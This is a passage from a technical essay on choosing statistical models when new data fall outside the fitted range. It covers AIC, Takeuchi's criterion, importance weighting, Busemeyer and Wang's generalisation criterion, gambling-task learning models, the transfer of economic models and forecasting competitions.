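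More data makes the analyst more confident in the wrong curve without making its prediction outside the data more accurate. With 1,000 observations and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the quadratic's AIC is on average about 57 lower than the line's. The quadratic's prediction at x = 3 has a standard error of 0.26 and is off by 1.27. With a million observations, the standard error falls to 0.008 but the prediction is still off by 1.27.

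The formula ax/(b + x) matches the truth exactly when a and b both equal 1. Like the line, it has two parameters, and with 1,000 observations both predictions at x = 3 have a standard error of about 0.03. The line still misses by 0.75 there, so the difference between these models comes from their shape. A saturating formula can do fairly well without being exactly right. The last column of the table shows a wrong curve with two adjustable constants, a ceiling and a rate, chosen to match the truth at x = 0.5 and x = 1. It stays within 0.006 of the truth between 0 and 1 and misses by only 0.09 at x = 3. At x = 10 it misses by about 0.24, because the truth has risen to 0.91 and the curve can't exceed its ceiling of 0.67.

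If the exact formula were among the candidates, AIC would tend to favour it only slightly. Its AIC would average about 1 lower than the quadratic's with 100 observations and about 3 lower with 1,000. The two curves are almost indistinguishable below x = 1 but differ by 1.27 at x = 3. Knowing that the quantity has a ceiling would help more than another thousand observations.

### The best parameters depend on the inputs

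Which line fits best depends on where the inputs lie. When they are spread evenly from 2 to 4, the best line for the same true curve has a slope of 0.065, about a seventh of the slope for inputs between 0 and 1. That line predicts 0.745 at x = 3, which is nearly perfect, but 0.58 at x = 0.5, where the true value is 0.33. The two lines differ because each is the best fit over its own range, not because either is badly estimated.

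A correctly specified model doesn't have this problem, as Tian (2024) explains in *Lecture 3*. If some parameter setting reproduces the true distribution of outcomes at every input, no other setting has a higher expected log-likelihood at any input. The same is true of any weighted average over inputs, so new inputs don't change which parameters the analyst should try to estimate.

One possible response is to use a model flexible enough to be nearly correct. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) describes an unresolved debate about whether flexible models need any correction for a shift, and points out that they can be misspecified too. In the example above, a high-degree polynomial would be nearly correct between 0 and 1, so a shift within that range would do little harm, but its prediction at x = 3 would still be unreliable.

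### What Takeuchi's criterion corrects

Takeuchi's criterion (TIC) puts his correction for misspecified models in place of AIC's k. *Difference image analysis* (2015), a paper on astronomical images, gives it as

TIC = −2 log L + 2 trace(I J⁻¹).

Both matrices describe the log-likelihood of single observations at the fitted parameters. I is the average of the gradient multiplied by its own transpose, so it measures how much the gradient varies between observations. J is the average curvature with its sign reversed, so it measures how sharply the average log-likelihood falls as the parameters move away from their fitted values. For a correct model in a large sample, the two matrices are equal and the trace is k.

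For example, suppose a model assumes normal data with a variance of 1 and estimates only the mean. If the true variance is 4, then I = 4 and J = 1, so the trace is 4. The variance of the fitted mean is four times what the model implies, and the corrected penalty is 8, compared with 2 under AIC.

TIC's correction to AIC has little to do with the failure at x = 3. For the line fitted between 0 and 1, with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, TIC's trace term is 3.03 where AIC counts 3 parameters, and this difference doesn't change which model is chosen. *Prediction Errors for Penalized Regressions based on Generalized Approximate Message Passing* (2022) classes TIC as an estimator of in-sample error, so it accounts for the line's wrong shape only at the inputs already in the data.

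TIC is also hard to compute. The same paper notes that inverting J takes time proportional to the cube of the number of parameters, and that the estimate fluctuates badly when J is nearly singular. *On the interplay between noise and curvature and its effect on optimization* (2019) handles this in neural networks by keeping only the directions with large curvature. According to *On Statistical Efficiency in Learning* (2020), few people use TIC, and nobody has established whether it is optimal in general. TIC may still be informative about in-distribution error. *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as Generalization Measures for DNNs Close to NTK Regime* (2026) reports that it tracks the gap between training and test performance in deep networks that behave almost like linear models during training.

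Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, tested whether measures used to predict generalisation remain useful when the inputs change. They trained many small image classifiers on clean pictures, computed AIC, TIC and dozens of other measures from the clean data, and then tested the classifiers on blurred, noisy or otherwise degraded pictures. They ranked classifiers by how little accuracy fell from the training data to the degraded images, so a classifier that was poor on both could still rank well. Measures that worked well for clean images did not reliably work well for degraded ones. Information criteria often ranked classifiers better on degraded images than on clean ones, but they were mediocre at picking the best one. On a scale where 0 is the best available classifier and 1 the worst, their choices scored 0.24 on average,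 compared with 0.39 for random choice and 0.18 for choosing by accuracy on held-out clean images.

### Making the old data resemble the new

Importance weighting aims the fit at the parameters that are best for the new inputs. Shimodaira developed the method in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). The importance weight of an observation is

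w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x),

the density of the new inputs at x divided by the density of the old ones. The weighted fit maximises

sum over i of w(xᵢ)^λ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, parameters).

Setting λ = 1 applies the weights in full, and λ = 0 gives ordinary maximum likelihood. Full weighting works because old inputs occur with density p_old, which cancels the denominator of the weight, so the average weighted log-likelihood over the old inputs equals the average unweighted log-likelihood over the new ones. As the sample grows, the weighted fit converges on the parameters that are best for the new inputs, even if the model is misspecified. This requires that the relation between input and outcome stay the same and that the weights be finite.

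The price is variance. Take the same true curve and a deliberately crude model, a constant. Of 100 old observations, 90 are at x = 1, where the truth is 0.5, and 10 are at x = 3, where it is 0.75. New inputs fall on the two points equally often, so the best constant for them is 0.625. The weights are 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 at x = 1 and 0.5/0.1 = 5 at x = 3. A standard measure of what uneven weights cost is the effective sample size,

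(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights).

Under full weighting, the effective sample size is 100²/277.8 = 36, so the weighted mean is as noisy as an ordinary mean of 36 observations. The last two columns of the table give the expected squared distance from the best constant at two levels of noise.

| Exponent λ | Fitted constant, on average | Effective sample size | Squared error, noise SD 0.1 | Squared error, noise SD 1 |
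|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.525 | 100 | 0.0101 | 0.0200 |
| 0.5 | 0.563 | 80 | 0.0040 | 0.0164 |
| 1 | 0.625 | 36 | 0.0003 | 0.0278 |

Full weighting is clearly best when the noise is low. When the noise is high, full weighting is worse than no weighting, and the compromise is better than both. If 90% of the new inputs were at x = 3, the effective sample size under full weighting would drop to 12. If the model had the correct shape, weighting would add variance without any benefit, and Shimodaira shows that equal weights are then optimal in large samples.

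### Choosing how strongly to weight

Shimodaira chooses λ with an information criterion that estimates the expected loss on the new inputs. It scores the fit by −2 times the log-likelihood with full weights, whatever λ produced the fit, and adds a penalty of Takeuchi's kind:

−2 [sum over i of w(xᵢ) log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, fitted parameters)] + 2 trace(I_λ J_λ⁻¹).

I_λ is Takeuchi's I with each observation's contribution multiplied by w^(1+λ), and J_λ is his J with each contribution multiplied by w^λ. If the old and new inputs have the same distribution, every weight is 1 and the criterion is TIC. Iba and Yano (2021) developed a related Bayesian criterion that uses posterior samples.

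Adapting cross-validation is even simpler. In *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007) multiply the loss on each held-out observation by its importance weight before averaging. They prove that the leave-one-out version is unbiased for the expected loss on new inputs of a model fitted to n − 1 observations. The proof holds for any loss function, model and fitting method, including classifiers, which the earlier criteria did not cover. It assumes that the weights are known, and Sugiyama and colleagues acknowledge that an unbiased score can still vary so much that it selects a poor model.

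Their main illustration fits a line to 150 noisy points on a wavy curve. The old inputs are normal around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the new ones are normal around 2 with a standard deviation of 0.25. Over 1,000 repeats, the average test error was 0.077 when weighted cross-validation chose λ and 0.356 when ordinary cross-validation did. Choosing the best λ with hindsight gave 0.069. Noise in the test outcomes accounts for about 0.06 of each figure, and subtracting it makes the ratio between the two methods' errors larger. With these inputs, full weighting gives an effective sample size of about 10, which is enough to fit a line but few other models.

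The benefits on real data were smaller. Sugiyama and colleagues classified brain signals in 14 recordings from five people, where the signals had drifted since the training session. Weighted cross-validation led to fewer errors than an unweighted classifier in five recordings, more in one, and the same number in eight. It led to fewer errors than ordinary cross-validation in three recordings and never to more. The largest improvement over the unweighted classifier was from 22.5% errors to 17.5%, and ordinary cross-validation gave the same improvement in that recording.

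Zhang and colleagues recently compared these rules on American birth records. They fitted a linear model of birth weight to small samples from 2016 and predicted birth weights in 2024, using the 2024 inputs but not the outcomes. Their method averages over fits with different exponents. The table shows how much each method's squared error exceeded that of the best method in each repeat, averaged over 1,000 repeats, in units of 0.01 kg².

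| Method | n = 50 | n = 100 | n = 150 | n = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 1.12 | 0.26 | 0.113 | 0.088 |
| Full weights | 1.42 | 0.35 | 0.183 | 0.099 |
| λ by Shimodaira's criterion | 1.27 | 0.28 | 0.120 | 0.072 |
| λ by weighted cross-validation | 1.10 | 0.23 | 0.105 | 0.070 |
| Average over exponents | 1.03 | 0.22 | 0.077 | 0.051 |

Full weighting did worst at every sample size. Shimodaira's criterion did worse than ignoring the shift until n reached 200, while weighted cross-validation did slightly better than ignoring it throughout. Averaging did best, as in van Ommen's simulations. With 200 observations, though, the gap between the best and worst methods was under 0.0005 squared kilograms, which hardly matters for predicting a baby's weight. In the simulations by Zhang and colleagues, ordinary least squares was competitive when samples were small and noisy, and stronger weighting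 did relatively better as the noise fell, as in the example of the constant.

Weighted criteria now also exist for problems with more candidate variables than observations. Cao, Imori and Ing (2025), in *High-Dimensional Importance-Weighted Information Criteria*, study a procedure that adds variables one at a time and stops where the following score is lowest:

[1 + s(m + 1)d²] × (weighted mean squared residual).

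Here m is the number of variables included, p is the number of candidate variables, and s is a constant. When very large weights are rare, d² is (log p)/n, so on AIC's scale the penalty per variable is roughly s log p instead of 2. Heavier tails in the weights increase the penalty, and the procedure cuts off extreme weights in either case. Cao and colleagues prove that the procedure reaches the optimal rate of convergence even if the linear model is wrong and the analyst doesn't know how many variables matter. The theorem requires s to be "sufficiently large", without giving a value, and requires old and new inputs to cover the same region.

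### Where the new range contains no old data

Every weighting method needs some old data wherever new inputs will fall. In the saturating example, suppose the new inputs lie between 2 and 4. The density of new inputs is then zero at every old observation, so every weight is zero and no data remain to fit the model to. Sugiyama and colleagues say they treat only "weak" extrapolation, into regions with few observations.

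In practice, analysts estimate the two densities, often with smooth curves that never reach zero, and the software then returns finite weights without a warning. Those weights are concentrated on the observations nearest to the new range. In the extreme case, with all the weight at x = 1 and unlimited data, the line becomes the tangent there and predicts 1.00 at x = 3, while the quadratic predicts 0.50. Both predictions are better than before, but they still miss by 0.25 because weighting can't supply the information that the curve levels off.

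The effective sample size is an unreliable warning because it only measures how unequal the weights are. *Transporting Randomized Trial Effects to Real-World Populations via Riesz-Calibrated Optimal Transport* (2026) compares two ways of weighting simulated trial participants to match a target population. As the overlap between the two groups shrank, the effective sample size fell from 828 to 134 for the better weights, but only from 899 to 644 for weights from a misspecified model. The misspecified model did not capture the shift between the groups, and its bias was four to seven times larger.

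*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compares 12 methods of producing 95% prediction intervals on seven real engineering data sets. For five of the data sets, one test required predictions in a range with no training data, such as the strength of concrete older than any specimen in the training set. In those tests, intervals from the 11 methods that always give an answer contained the true value only 46% of the time on average.

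The twelfth method uses importance weights and gives no interval when the weights can't support a finite one. Under the soft shift, its intervals covered about 95% of the points that received one, and it gave fewer intervals where the effective sample size was small. On the data set where the effective sample size was 12, it gave no interval 54% of the time. Replacing the estimated weights with exact ones did not help, and slightly fewer points received intervals. On the five data sets with no overlap, it gave no interval 98% of the time, which is the right result. On one of these, about ship engines, it gave no intervals at all even though the effective sample size was 86. That number describes only the old observations, none of which lay in the new range.

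Lawal and colleagues also tested model selection by tuning eight of the methods on held-out data from the old range and checking whether larger gains on that data went with larger gains on the test data. The rank correlation between the two gains was 0.33 for new data from the old distribution, 0.40 under the soft shift and 0.04 under the hard shift. Under the hard shift, the tuned version beat the default settings in 49% of cases.

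That average combines large effects in both directions. One method was a Gaussian process, a flexible curve whose behaviour away from the data depends on an assumption about how quickly the true function varies. On two data sets, the same change to this assumption did better on held-out data from the old range. In the new range, the change improved the interval score of one version of the method by 60% for the heating needs of buildings but made it 419% worse for the ship engines.

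## Testing models on conditions they were not fitted to

Scores from the old range can be a poor guide to a new one, so a more direct test is to fit each model under some conditions and score it under others. Busemeyer and Wang (2000), in *Model Comparisons and Model Selections Based on Generalization Criterion Methodology*, formalised this test as the generalisation criterion, which they trace to a 1951 paper by Mosier. The criterion requires data from at least two sets of conditions, but no parameter count or estimate of how often each input occurs.

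### Splitting the design

Cross-validation usually splits the sample at random, so both parts contain the same conditions. Busemeyer and Wang's generalisation criterion splits the list of conditions instead. In a drug trial, cross-validation would hold out a few patients at every dose, while the generalisation criterion might hold out everyone who received 100 mg.

1. Divide the conditions into a calibration set and a generalisation set. The calibration set must be rich enough to estimate the parameters, and the generalisation set must include conditions where the models disagree.
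2. Fit every model to the calibration set.
3. Check the standard errors of the parameters. If they are too large, return to step 1.
4. Predict the generalisation set without changing the fitted parameters. If the models make nearly the same predictions, return to step 1.
5. Measure each model's error against the outcomes in the generalisation set.
6. Select the model with the smallest error.

Steps 3 and 4 don't use the held-out outcomes, so an analyst can redraw the split at those points without favouring any model. The procedure doesn't penalise complexity directly. Extra parameters always help in step 2, but they help in step 5 only if they captured a pattern that also holds in the held-out conditions. After the test, the analyst can refit the models to all the data to improve the parameter estimates.

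The method assumes that the same parameter values hold in both sets of conditions. It suits regression curves, which give a prediction for any input, but not a model with a separate average for each dose, which gives no prediction for new doses. Busemeyer and Wang suggest weaker versions for harder cases. One allows every model the same number of new parameters in the generalisation set. Another fits models to one kind of measurement and predicts a different kind. Busemeyer and Townsend did this in 1993, when they fitted models to people's choices and then predicted how long the choices took.

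### Two worked examples

The first example is an invented study of shoppers. The probability of buying a product rises with its utility along an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. Utility has 500 levels, from 0.01 to 5. The candidate models are a straight line, a polynomial and a logistic curve. The logistic curve is also S-shaped and bounded by 0 and 1, but its exact shape differs from the true curve's. Busemeyer and Wang used the true probabilities instead of samples, so none of the error comes from chance.

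In one version, they fitted the models to the middle 100 levels and used them to predict the other 400. The table shows how far each model's expected log-likelihood falls short of the true curve's, summed over the levels. For the last column, they fitted and scored the models on all 500 levels.

| Model | Parameters | Error on the 100 fitted levels | Error on the 400 held-out levels | Error when fitted to all 500 |
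|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 2 | 0.0152 | 95.7 | 31.5 |
| Fifth-degree polynomial | 6 | 0.0000 | 9.56 | 0.006 |
| Logistic curve | 2 | 0.0002 | 3.64 | 1.75 |

The polynomial is best on any levels used to fit it, and the logistic curve is best on the held-out ones.

In the other version, they fitted a line, a cubic and a logistic curve to the lowest 350 levels and predicted the top 150. The cubic had the smallest error on the fitted levels, 0.21 against 1.61 for the logistic curve. The paper gives the same held-out errors as before, 9.56 and 3.64, which is almost certainly a misprint because the split and the polynomial are both different. Applying the published coefficients to the top 150 levels gives an error of about 40 for the cubic and 0.2 for the logistic curve, so the logistic curve still predicts better, by a much wider margin. The cubic peaks just before the end of the fitted range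 and then falls, so at the top of the scale it predicts that 39% of shoppers will buy, when the true figure is over 99%. The line predicts more than 100% at every held-out level.

The second example simulates choices using the design of a real experiment, in which students chose between two gambles with 29 combinations of payoffs and probabilities. Busemeyer and Wang simulated 2,000 choices per combination. They fitted three models to the 17 combinations with small and medium payoffs, then predicted choices for the 12 with large payoffs, and averaged the results over 55 repeats. In the model that generated the data, preference depends on the difference in expected utility divided by the variance of that difference. Raising all the payoffs increases the variance faster than the difference, so choices move towards 50:50.

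| Model | Includes the variance | AIC, small and medium payoffs | Error, large payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 parameter | No | 841 | 6,420 |
| 6 parameters | No | 45 | 74,216 |
| 2 parameters | Yes | 177 | 272 |

Both scores are relative to the true model, and the error is twice the shortfall in log-likelihood. The six-parameter model's AIC is better than the two-parameter model's by 132, an overwhelming margin. On large payoffs, however, the six-parameter model's error is about 270 times that of the two-parameter model and 12 times that of the one-parameter model. A model that omits the variance predicts that choices become more lopsided as payoffs grow, when in fact they become less so. The six parameters let the model approximate the effect of the variance where it had data, but not elsewhere.

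Both demonstrations are by advocates of the method, and in both the winning model shares a decisive feature with the truth. They show that the test can find such a model when it is among the candidates. They also count against crediting simplicity for the result, because the line finished last and the logistic curve first, though each has two parameters.

### Larger samples and the drift towards complexity

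Busemeyer and Wang argue that AIC and cross-validation increasingly favour the most complex model as samples grow. With AIC, the difference in fit per observation settles at a fixed value, while the penalty per observation shrinks to zero. With cross-validation, the two halves of a very large sample are almost identical, so scoring models on either half gives nearly the same ranking.

In the shopping example, suppose the analyst fits both models to m observations at each of the 500 utility levels. The polynomial's −2 log L is lower than the logistic curve's by at least 3.5m on average, and its AIC penalty is 8 higher. Two or three observations per level are therefore enough for AIC to prefer the polynomial, while BIC needs about ten.

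This drift occurs only when the larger model is closer to the truth under the conditions in the sample. As samples grow, AIC does not admit useless parameters more often, and BIC admits them less often. But when every candidate is wrong, a more flexible one usually comes closer to the truth. Choosing the polynomial is also correct by AIC's standard, because it predicts new purchases better at utilities between 0.01 and 5. Busemeyer and Wang accept this. They recommend cross-validation for predicting another replication of the same design, and suggest that it or AIC could be used to shortlist models for a generalisation test.

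The philosopher Malcolm Forster described the same gap in 2000 by distinguishing errors of estimation, which arise because a limited sample gives imperfect parameter values, from errors of extrapolation, which arise because even the best values for one domain can predict badly in another. The standard criteria mostly deal with estimation. The shopping example has no estimation error, yet the cubic still misses by 61 percentage points at the top of the scale. Forster thought that simplicity might also help to control extrapolation errors, in which case AIC and its relatives implement only part of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. In the ecology case study *AIC and the challenge of complexity*, Moll, Steel and Montgomery argue that future observations are unlikely to come from the same distribution as the fitted data, which limits the support AIC gives to simplicity.

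Forster (2006) later argued in *A Philosopher's Guide to Empirical Success* that even cross-validated fit does not fully capture a theory's success, because a successful theory also yields independent measurements of the same quantity that agree. For a statistical model, this means estimating a parameter under two sets of conditions and checking that the values match, which is close to the assumption behind the generalisation criterion.

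### Eight learning models and two gambling tasks

Ahn, Busemeyer and colleagues (2008), in *Comparison of decision learning models using the generalization criterion method*, applied the criterion to people. Each participant played two card games, the Iowa and Soochow gambling tasks, drawing repeatedly from four decks with unknown payoffs. In both games, two decks make money in the long run and two lose it. Dai, Kerestes and colleagues (2015), in *An improved cognitive model of the Iowa and Soochow Gambling Tasks*, explain that one of the good decks in the Iowa task also wins on most draws. In the Soochow task, both good decks lose on four draws out of five and make up for it on the fifth, so a player who chooses the decks that win most often ends up with the bad ones.

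The eight models combined two ways of valuing gains and losses, two learning rules and two rules for how consistently people act on what they have learned. The learning rules matter most here. The delta rule updates a player's expectation only for the deck just chosen, moving it towards the latest outcome. Under the decay rule, expectations for all four decks shrink towards zero on every draw, and the latest outcome is added to the expectation for the chosen deck.

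For each participant, Ahn, Busemeyer and colleagues estimated the parameters from one game and predicted play in the other. They scored the models on how well they fitted the data, predicted the next choice and predicted a whole sequence of choices. Models generalised well if they valued gains and losses according to prospect theory, in which sensitivity falls as amounts grow and losses can weigh more than gains.

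The best learning rule depended on the test. *A Model-Based fMRI Analysis With Hierarchical Bayesian Parameter Estimation* (Ahn, Krawitz and colleagues) reports that the decay rule had the best fit by BIC. *Validating the PVL-Delta model for the Iowa gambling task* (Steingroever, Wetzels and Wagenmakers, 2013) reports that the best model for whole sequences under new payoffs used the delta rule. *A Simplified Model of Choice Behavior under Uncertainty* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2016) also cites a smaller simulation error for the delta rule. The two generalisation tests also gave different results, and the 2008 paper concluded that short-term and long-term predictions need different learning models.

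Later papers differ on which model performed best. Dai and colleagues name a combination with the decay rule. In *A Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Models for the Iowa Gambling Task*, Steingroever, Wetzels and Wagenmakers (2013) name a delta-rule model that differs slightly from the one they pick out for simulation in their other paper. All three models use prospect theory.

In *Evaluating generalizability and parameter consistency in learning models*, Yechiam and Busemeyer (2008) compared the two rules more cleanly, using models with three parameters each. AIC and BIC penalise both models equally, so they do not correct for any difference in flexibility. Ninety students played three two-button games with different payoffs. The decay rule fitted better in two games and about equally well in the third, where one button's payoffs varied enormously. Parameters fitted to the third game predicted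 choices in the other two better than random guessing for 74% of students under the delta rule and 59% under the decay rule.

That result depends heavily on the game used for fitting. With parameters from either of the other games, both rules beat random guessing for fewer than 40% of students. The high-variance game had the worst fit of the three, yet only its parameters carried over to other games. Even so, the delta rule's parameters were hardly stable, since the correlation between students' estimates in different games never exceeded 0.24.

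Dai and colleagues fitted 18 models to 53 people, about half of them opiate users, who had played both card games. The two criteria did not conflict, as one model with the decay rule fitted best in both games and had the most consistent parameters across them. Steingroever and colleagues suspect that the choice patterns in each data set cause these reversals, since some groups of healthy players favour the profitable decks and others favour the decks that rarely lose. The evidence therefore supports testing on new conditions more strongly than it supports either learning rule. Fit did not reliably predict generalisation, and success on one new task was only a limited guide to success on another.

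### Groups, blocks and moving cut-offs

The same idea works for observational data. The analyst must choose which observations to hold out together, and that choice determines what kind of shift the test simulates.

Leaving out whole groups simulates a move to a new group, such as another hospital or another kind of task. Groups can differ both in their inputs and in how outcomes depend on those inputs, so this split can expose a changed relation as well as a covariate shift. Suppose there are ten hospitals with 20 patients each, and the standard deviation is 1 for outcomes within a hospital and 1 for averages across hospitals. A model with a separate average for each hospital has a mean squared error of 1.05 when the analyst leaves out one patient at a time. When the analyst leaves out one hospital at a time and predicts its outcomes from the average of the others, the error is 2.12. METR,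 an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has held out whole families of tasks in this way.

Blocking holds out a continuous stretch of space or time to imitate prediction for an unvisited region or a missing period. A random split would make the test far too easy, because each held-out point would have close neighbours in the training set. For example, if the correlation between daily readings is 0.9 for neighbouring days and shrinks by the same factor with each further day, predicting one missing day from the days on either side leaves about 10% of the variance unexplained, but predicting ten days beyond the end of the record leaves 88%. The held-out block must be at the edge of the data to test extrapolation, since a block in the middle tests interpolation across a gap.

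A backtest with a moving cut-off imitates real forecasting. The analyst fits the method to data up to a past date, predicts a fixed distance ahead, moves the date forward and repeats. The test therefore includes any changes in the relation that occurred during the record. It should predict the same distance ahead as the real forecast. It should also use only information available at each cut-off, and this restriction applies to the list of candidate formulas as well as the data. Tests of scaling laws, which relate an AI system's performance to the resources used to train it, often replace the date with size, by fitting small systems and predicting larger ones.

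### How the test can go wrong

The held-out conditions may not resemble those for which predictions are needed. In the earlier example of the saturating relation x/(1 + x), again with unlimited data between 0 and 1, an analyst who fits a line and a quadratic to inputs below 0.5 and tests them between 0.5 and 1 will select the quadratic, whose mean squared error in the test is about a quarter of the line's. But after both are refitted to all the data, the line is closer to the truth at x = 3, which is much further outside the fitted range than the test inputs were.

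Holding out a wider range and checking whether the models' ranking changes with distance both help, but the choice of candidate models may matter more. In the same test, the curve 0.6(1 − (2/3)⁴ˣ), which has a ceiling and matches the true values at x = 0.25 and x = 0.5, has an error about 30 times smaller than the quadratic's. Even a short test can identify a suitable shape if the analyst has included one among the candidates. However, no test on old data can rule out a later change in the relation.

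Independent shifts are also scarce. The gambling simulation had 24,000 held-out choices per repeat, but they all tested the same change, from smaller payoffs to larger ones. With eight years of monthly data, a two-year horizon and a first cut-off after two years, an analyst can run 49 backtests, but can fit only three test periods that don't overlap. If two models are equally good, one or the other will win all three a quarter of the time. With six independent test periods, the chance that one model wins them all falls to 3%. Analysts should therefore count shifts rather than observations, although a difference as large as the one in the gambling simulation is informative even from a single shift. Repeatedly partitioning the conditions at random gives more tests, but many of them are mild interpolations. Busemeyer and Wang expect a skilful partition to be more diagnostic than a random one.

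Choosing the model with the best test score can itself cause overfitting. If 20 equally good models have scores with independent, normally distributed noise, the best score will be about 1.9 standard deviations above the average by luck. With 100 models, it will be about 2.5 above. Redrawing the split after seeing the errors creates a similar problem, since some split may favour almost any model. The remedy is to compare few models, fix the split in advance and reserve another set of conditions for testing the winner. When only three sets are available, reserving one is a serious loss, and it is often better to keep several models than to treat the winner as the best.

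### Averaging the candidates

Averaging the predictions of several models protects against choosing the wrong one. With weights that are non-negative and add up to 1, the squared error of the average is

(weighted average of the models' squared errors) − (weighted spread of their predictions),

where the spread is the mean squared distance from the averaged prediction. The average can't do worse than a typical member, and it gains most when the models disagree. In the saturating example, the line predicts 1.50 at x = 3 and the quadratic −0.52. Their simple average is 0.49, only 0.26 from the truth and better than either. That is partly luck. At x = 10 the average misses by 10.8, while the line misses by 3.9.

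The weights should be chosen as carefully as the model. With 1,000 observations, the AIC difference of about 57 between these two models gives the line an Akaike weight of less than one in a trillion. The averaged prediction is then almost identical to the quadratic's, even where the two models disagree most. Weights based on errors under held-out conditions are more relevant, but a few shifts aren't enough to estimate them precisely. Equal weights avoid that noise but give bad models as much influence as good ones. Averaging beat selection in van Ommen's simulations and in the birth-weight study by Zhang and colleagues, but those shifts were mild.

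No weighting can remove an error that all the candidates share. If the errors average zero, are equally large and have pairwise correlations of 0.8, averaging ten models reduces the expected squared error by only 18%, and averaging any number of them can't reduce it by more than 20%. When all the predictions lie on the same side of the truth, so does every average. In the saturating example, neither the line nor the tangent to the true curve at x = 1 levels off. The true value at x = 3 is 0.75, but both models predict at least 1.00, as does every weighted average of them.

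## Evidence for and against simpler models in new settings

The examples so far, mostly invented or simulated, only partly support simpler models. A line predicted better than a quadratic far from the data, but a logistic curve predicted much better than a line with the same number of parameters. Economists, forecasters and machine-learning researchers have compared simple and flexible models on real data, and their results only partly agree.

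### Predicting what a lottery is worth to people

*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2023) is one of the most direct comparisons. It predicted people's certainty equivalents for lotteries with two possible prizes. A certainty equivalent is the sure payment that a person values as much as a given lottery. The data came from 44 groups of participants in 14 papers, with 72 to 8,906 answers per group. One study of risk preferences in different countries supplied 30 of the groups.

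Two economic models competed with two general-purpose algorithms. Expected utility theory values a lottery at the average utility of its prizes, and the version tested has one parameter, which sets how quickly extra money loses its appeal. Cumulative prospect theory has four parameters. Two of them bend the utility curve, one for gains and one for losses. The other two, γ and δ, convert the probability p of the larger prize into a decision weight:

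w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ).

With δ = 1 and γ = 0.6, for instance, a 1% chance counts as about 6%. The algorithms, which Andrews and colleagues call black boxes, were a random forest and kernel regression. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, and kernel regression relies mainly on the training lotteries most similar to the new one.

Within a single group, the black boxes predicted slightly better. Under tenfold cross-validation, each of them had a lower error than both economic models in 38 of the 44 groups. On average, prospect theory's error was 6% higher than the random forest's, and expected utility's was 21% higher. The number of parameters did not reliably predict these errors. A version of prospect theory with only γ free had an error 12% higher than the forest's, while the error of a version with two free parameters for the utility curve was 22% higher.

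The ranking reversed when the models predicted a different group. Andrews and colleagues fitted each model to one group and measured its error on each of the others, which they call transfer error. This gives 1,892 pairs of groups. Some groups are harder to predict than others, so they also divided each error by the lowest error that any method achieved when fitted to the target group itself. A ratio of 1 means that using another group's data did not raise the error above that minimum.

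This ratio ranged from 1.02 at the 5th percentile to 2.62 at the 95th for prospect theory, and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. Both methods transferred almost perfectly between some groups, but the forest's bad cases were much worse. The forest's error was sometimes far higher than prospect theory's and rarely far lower.

These ranges also work as forecasts. If a new group comes from the same population of groups as the old ones, its ratio will fall in the range with some minimum probability, whatever that population looks like. This minimum was 81% in the 2023 version, and a revision by Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2024) raised it to 86% for the same range. The economic models still transferred better when each paper counted as one domain, so that the 30 groups from one study could not dominate the result.

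Andrews and colleagues found that tuning the black boxes by cross-validation within the training group led to larger transfer errors than the default settings did. Leaving them untuned in the main comparison therefore does not seem to have put them at a disadvantage.

### New people or new lotteries

The black boxes did worse than the other methods only when the lotteries changed as well as the people. Between the 30 country samples, where the people differed but the lotteries were nearly the same, the ranges of transfer error were indistinguishable for all the methods. Of these samples, 29 used the same 27 lotteries and the other used 23 of those. This is evidence against the explanation that flexible algorithms do worse because they learn the quirks of one group of people, which the next group does not share.

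When the relation between lotteries and valuations changed, the predictions of economic models and black boxes worsened about equally, but when the lotteries themselves changed (a covariate shift), the black boxes' predictions worsened more. Andrews and colleagues illustrate this with three invented data sets of one observation each. In the first, people value an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3. Expected utility theory can match this exactly with the right parameter, and so can a decision tree that predicts $3 for everything. In the second, people value the same lottery at $4, so both predictions are $1 too low. The third has a new lottery, which pays $20 with a 10% chance and $10 otherwise, and people value it at $11. Expected utility theory predicts just under $11, while the tree still predicts $3.

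The 2024 revision tested this explanation by fitting models to some lotteries and predicting others. The economic models' lead was even larger than in the main comparison.

Prospect theory has only four parameters, but it can imitate a wide range of behaviour on two-prize lotteries, so inflexibility does not explain its success on new lotteries. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) reviews a measure of restrictiveness, calculated by fitting a model to randomly generated patterns of behaviour. A model that can match any pattern scores 0, and one that does no better than a crude baseline scores 1. Prospect theory scores 0.28 on two-prize lotteries, so its good fit there is weak evidence that it has the right structure. Its success on new lotteries is better evidence. The model specifies how prizes and probabilities combine, so an answer about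 one lottery helps predict answers about all the others.

Liang cites one similar finding, by Gechter and colleagues (2019), that structural economic models gave better policy recommendations than black boxes for cash-transfer programmes in new contexts. Liang thinks more evidence is needed to establish how widely the pattern holds. Two-prize lotteries are also a favourable case for theory, since economists have spent decades refining these formulas on this kind of choice.

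### Forecasting competitions

Forecasting has a longer record. Since the 1980s, the researcher Spyros Makridakis has organised large backtests as competitions, in which entrants forecast the withheld final stretch of many real time series.

In *The M3-Competition*, Makridakis and Hibon (2000) compared 24 forecasting methods on 3,003 time series, mostly from business and economics. They concluded that complex statistical methods do not necessarily forecast better than simple ones. The most successful entry was the Theta method. Hyndman and Billah later showed that it amounts to simple exponential smoothing, which averages past values with less weight on older ones, plus a trend with half the slope of a fitted straight line.

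Halving a fitted slope looks arbitrary, but a short calculation shows why it can work. Let b be the true slope, v the variance of the fitted slope, and c the fraction of the fitted slope that the forecaster uses. At h steps ahead, the slope's contribution to the expected squared error is

h²[(1 − c)²b² + c²v].

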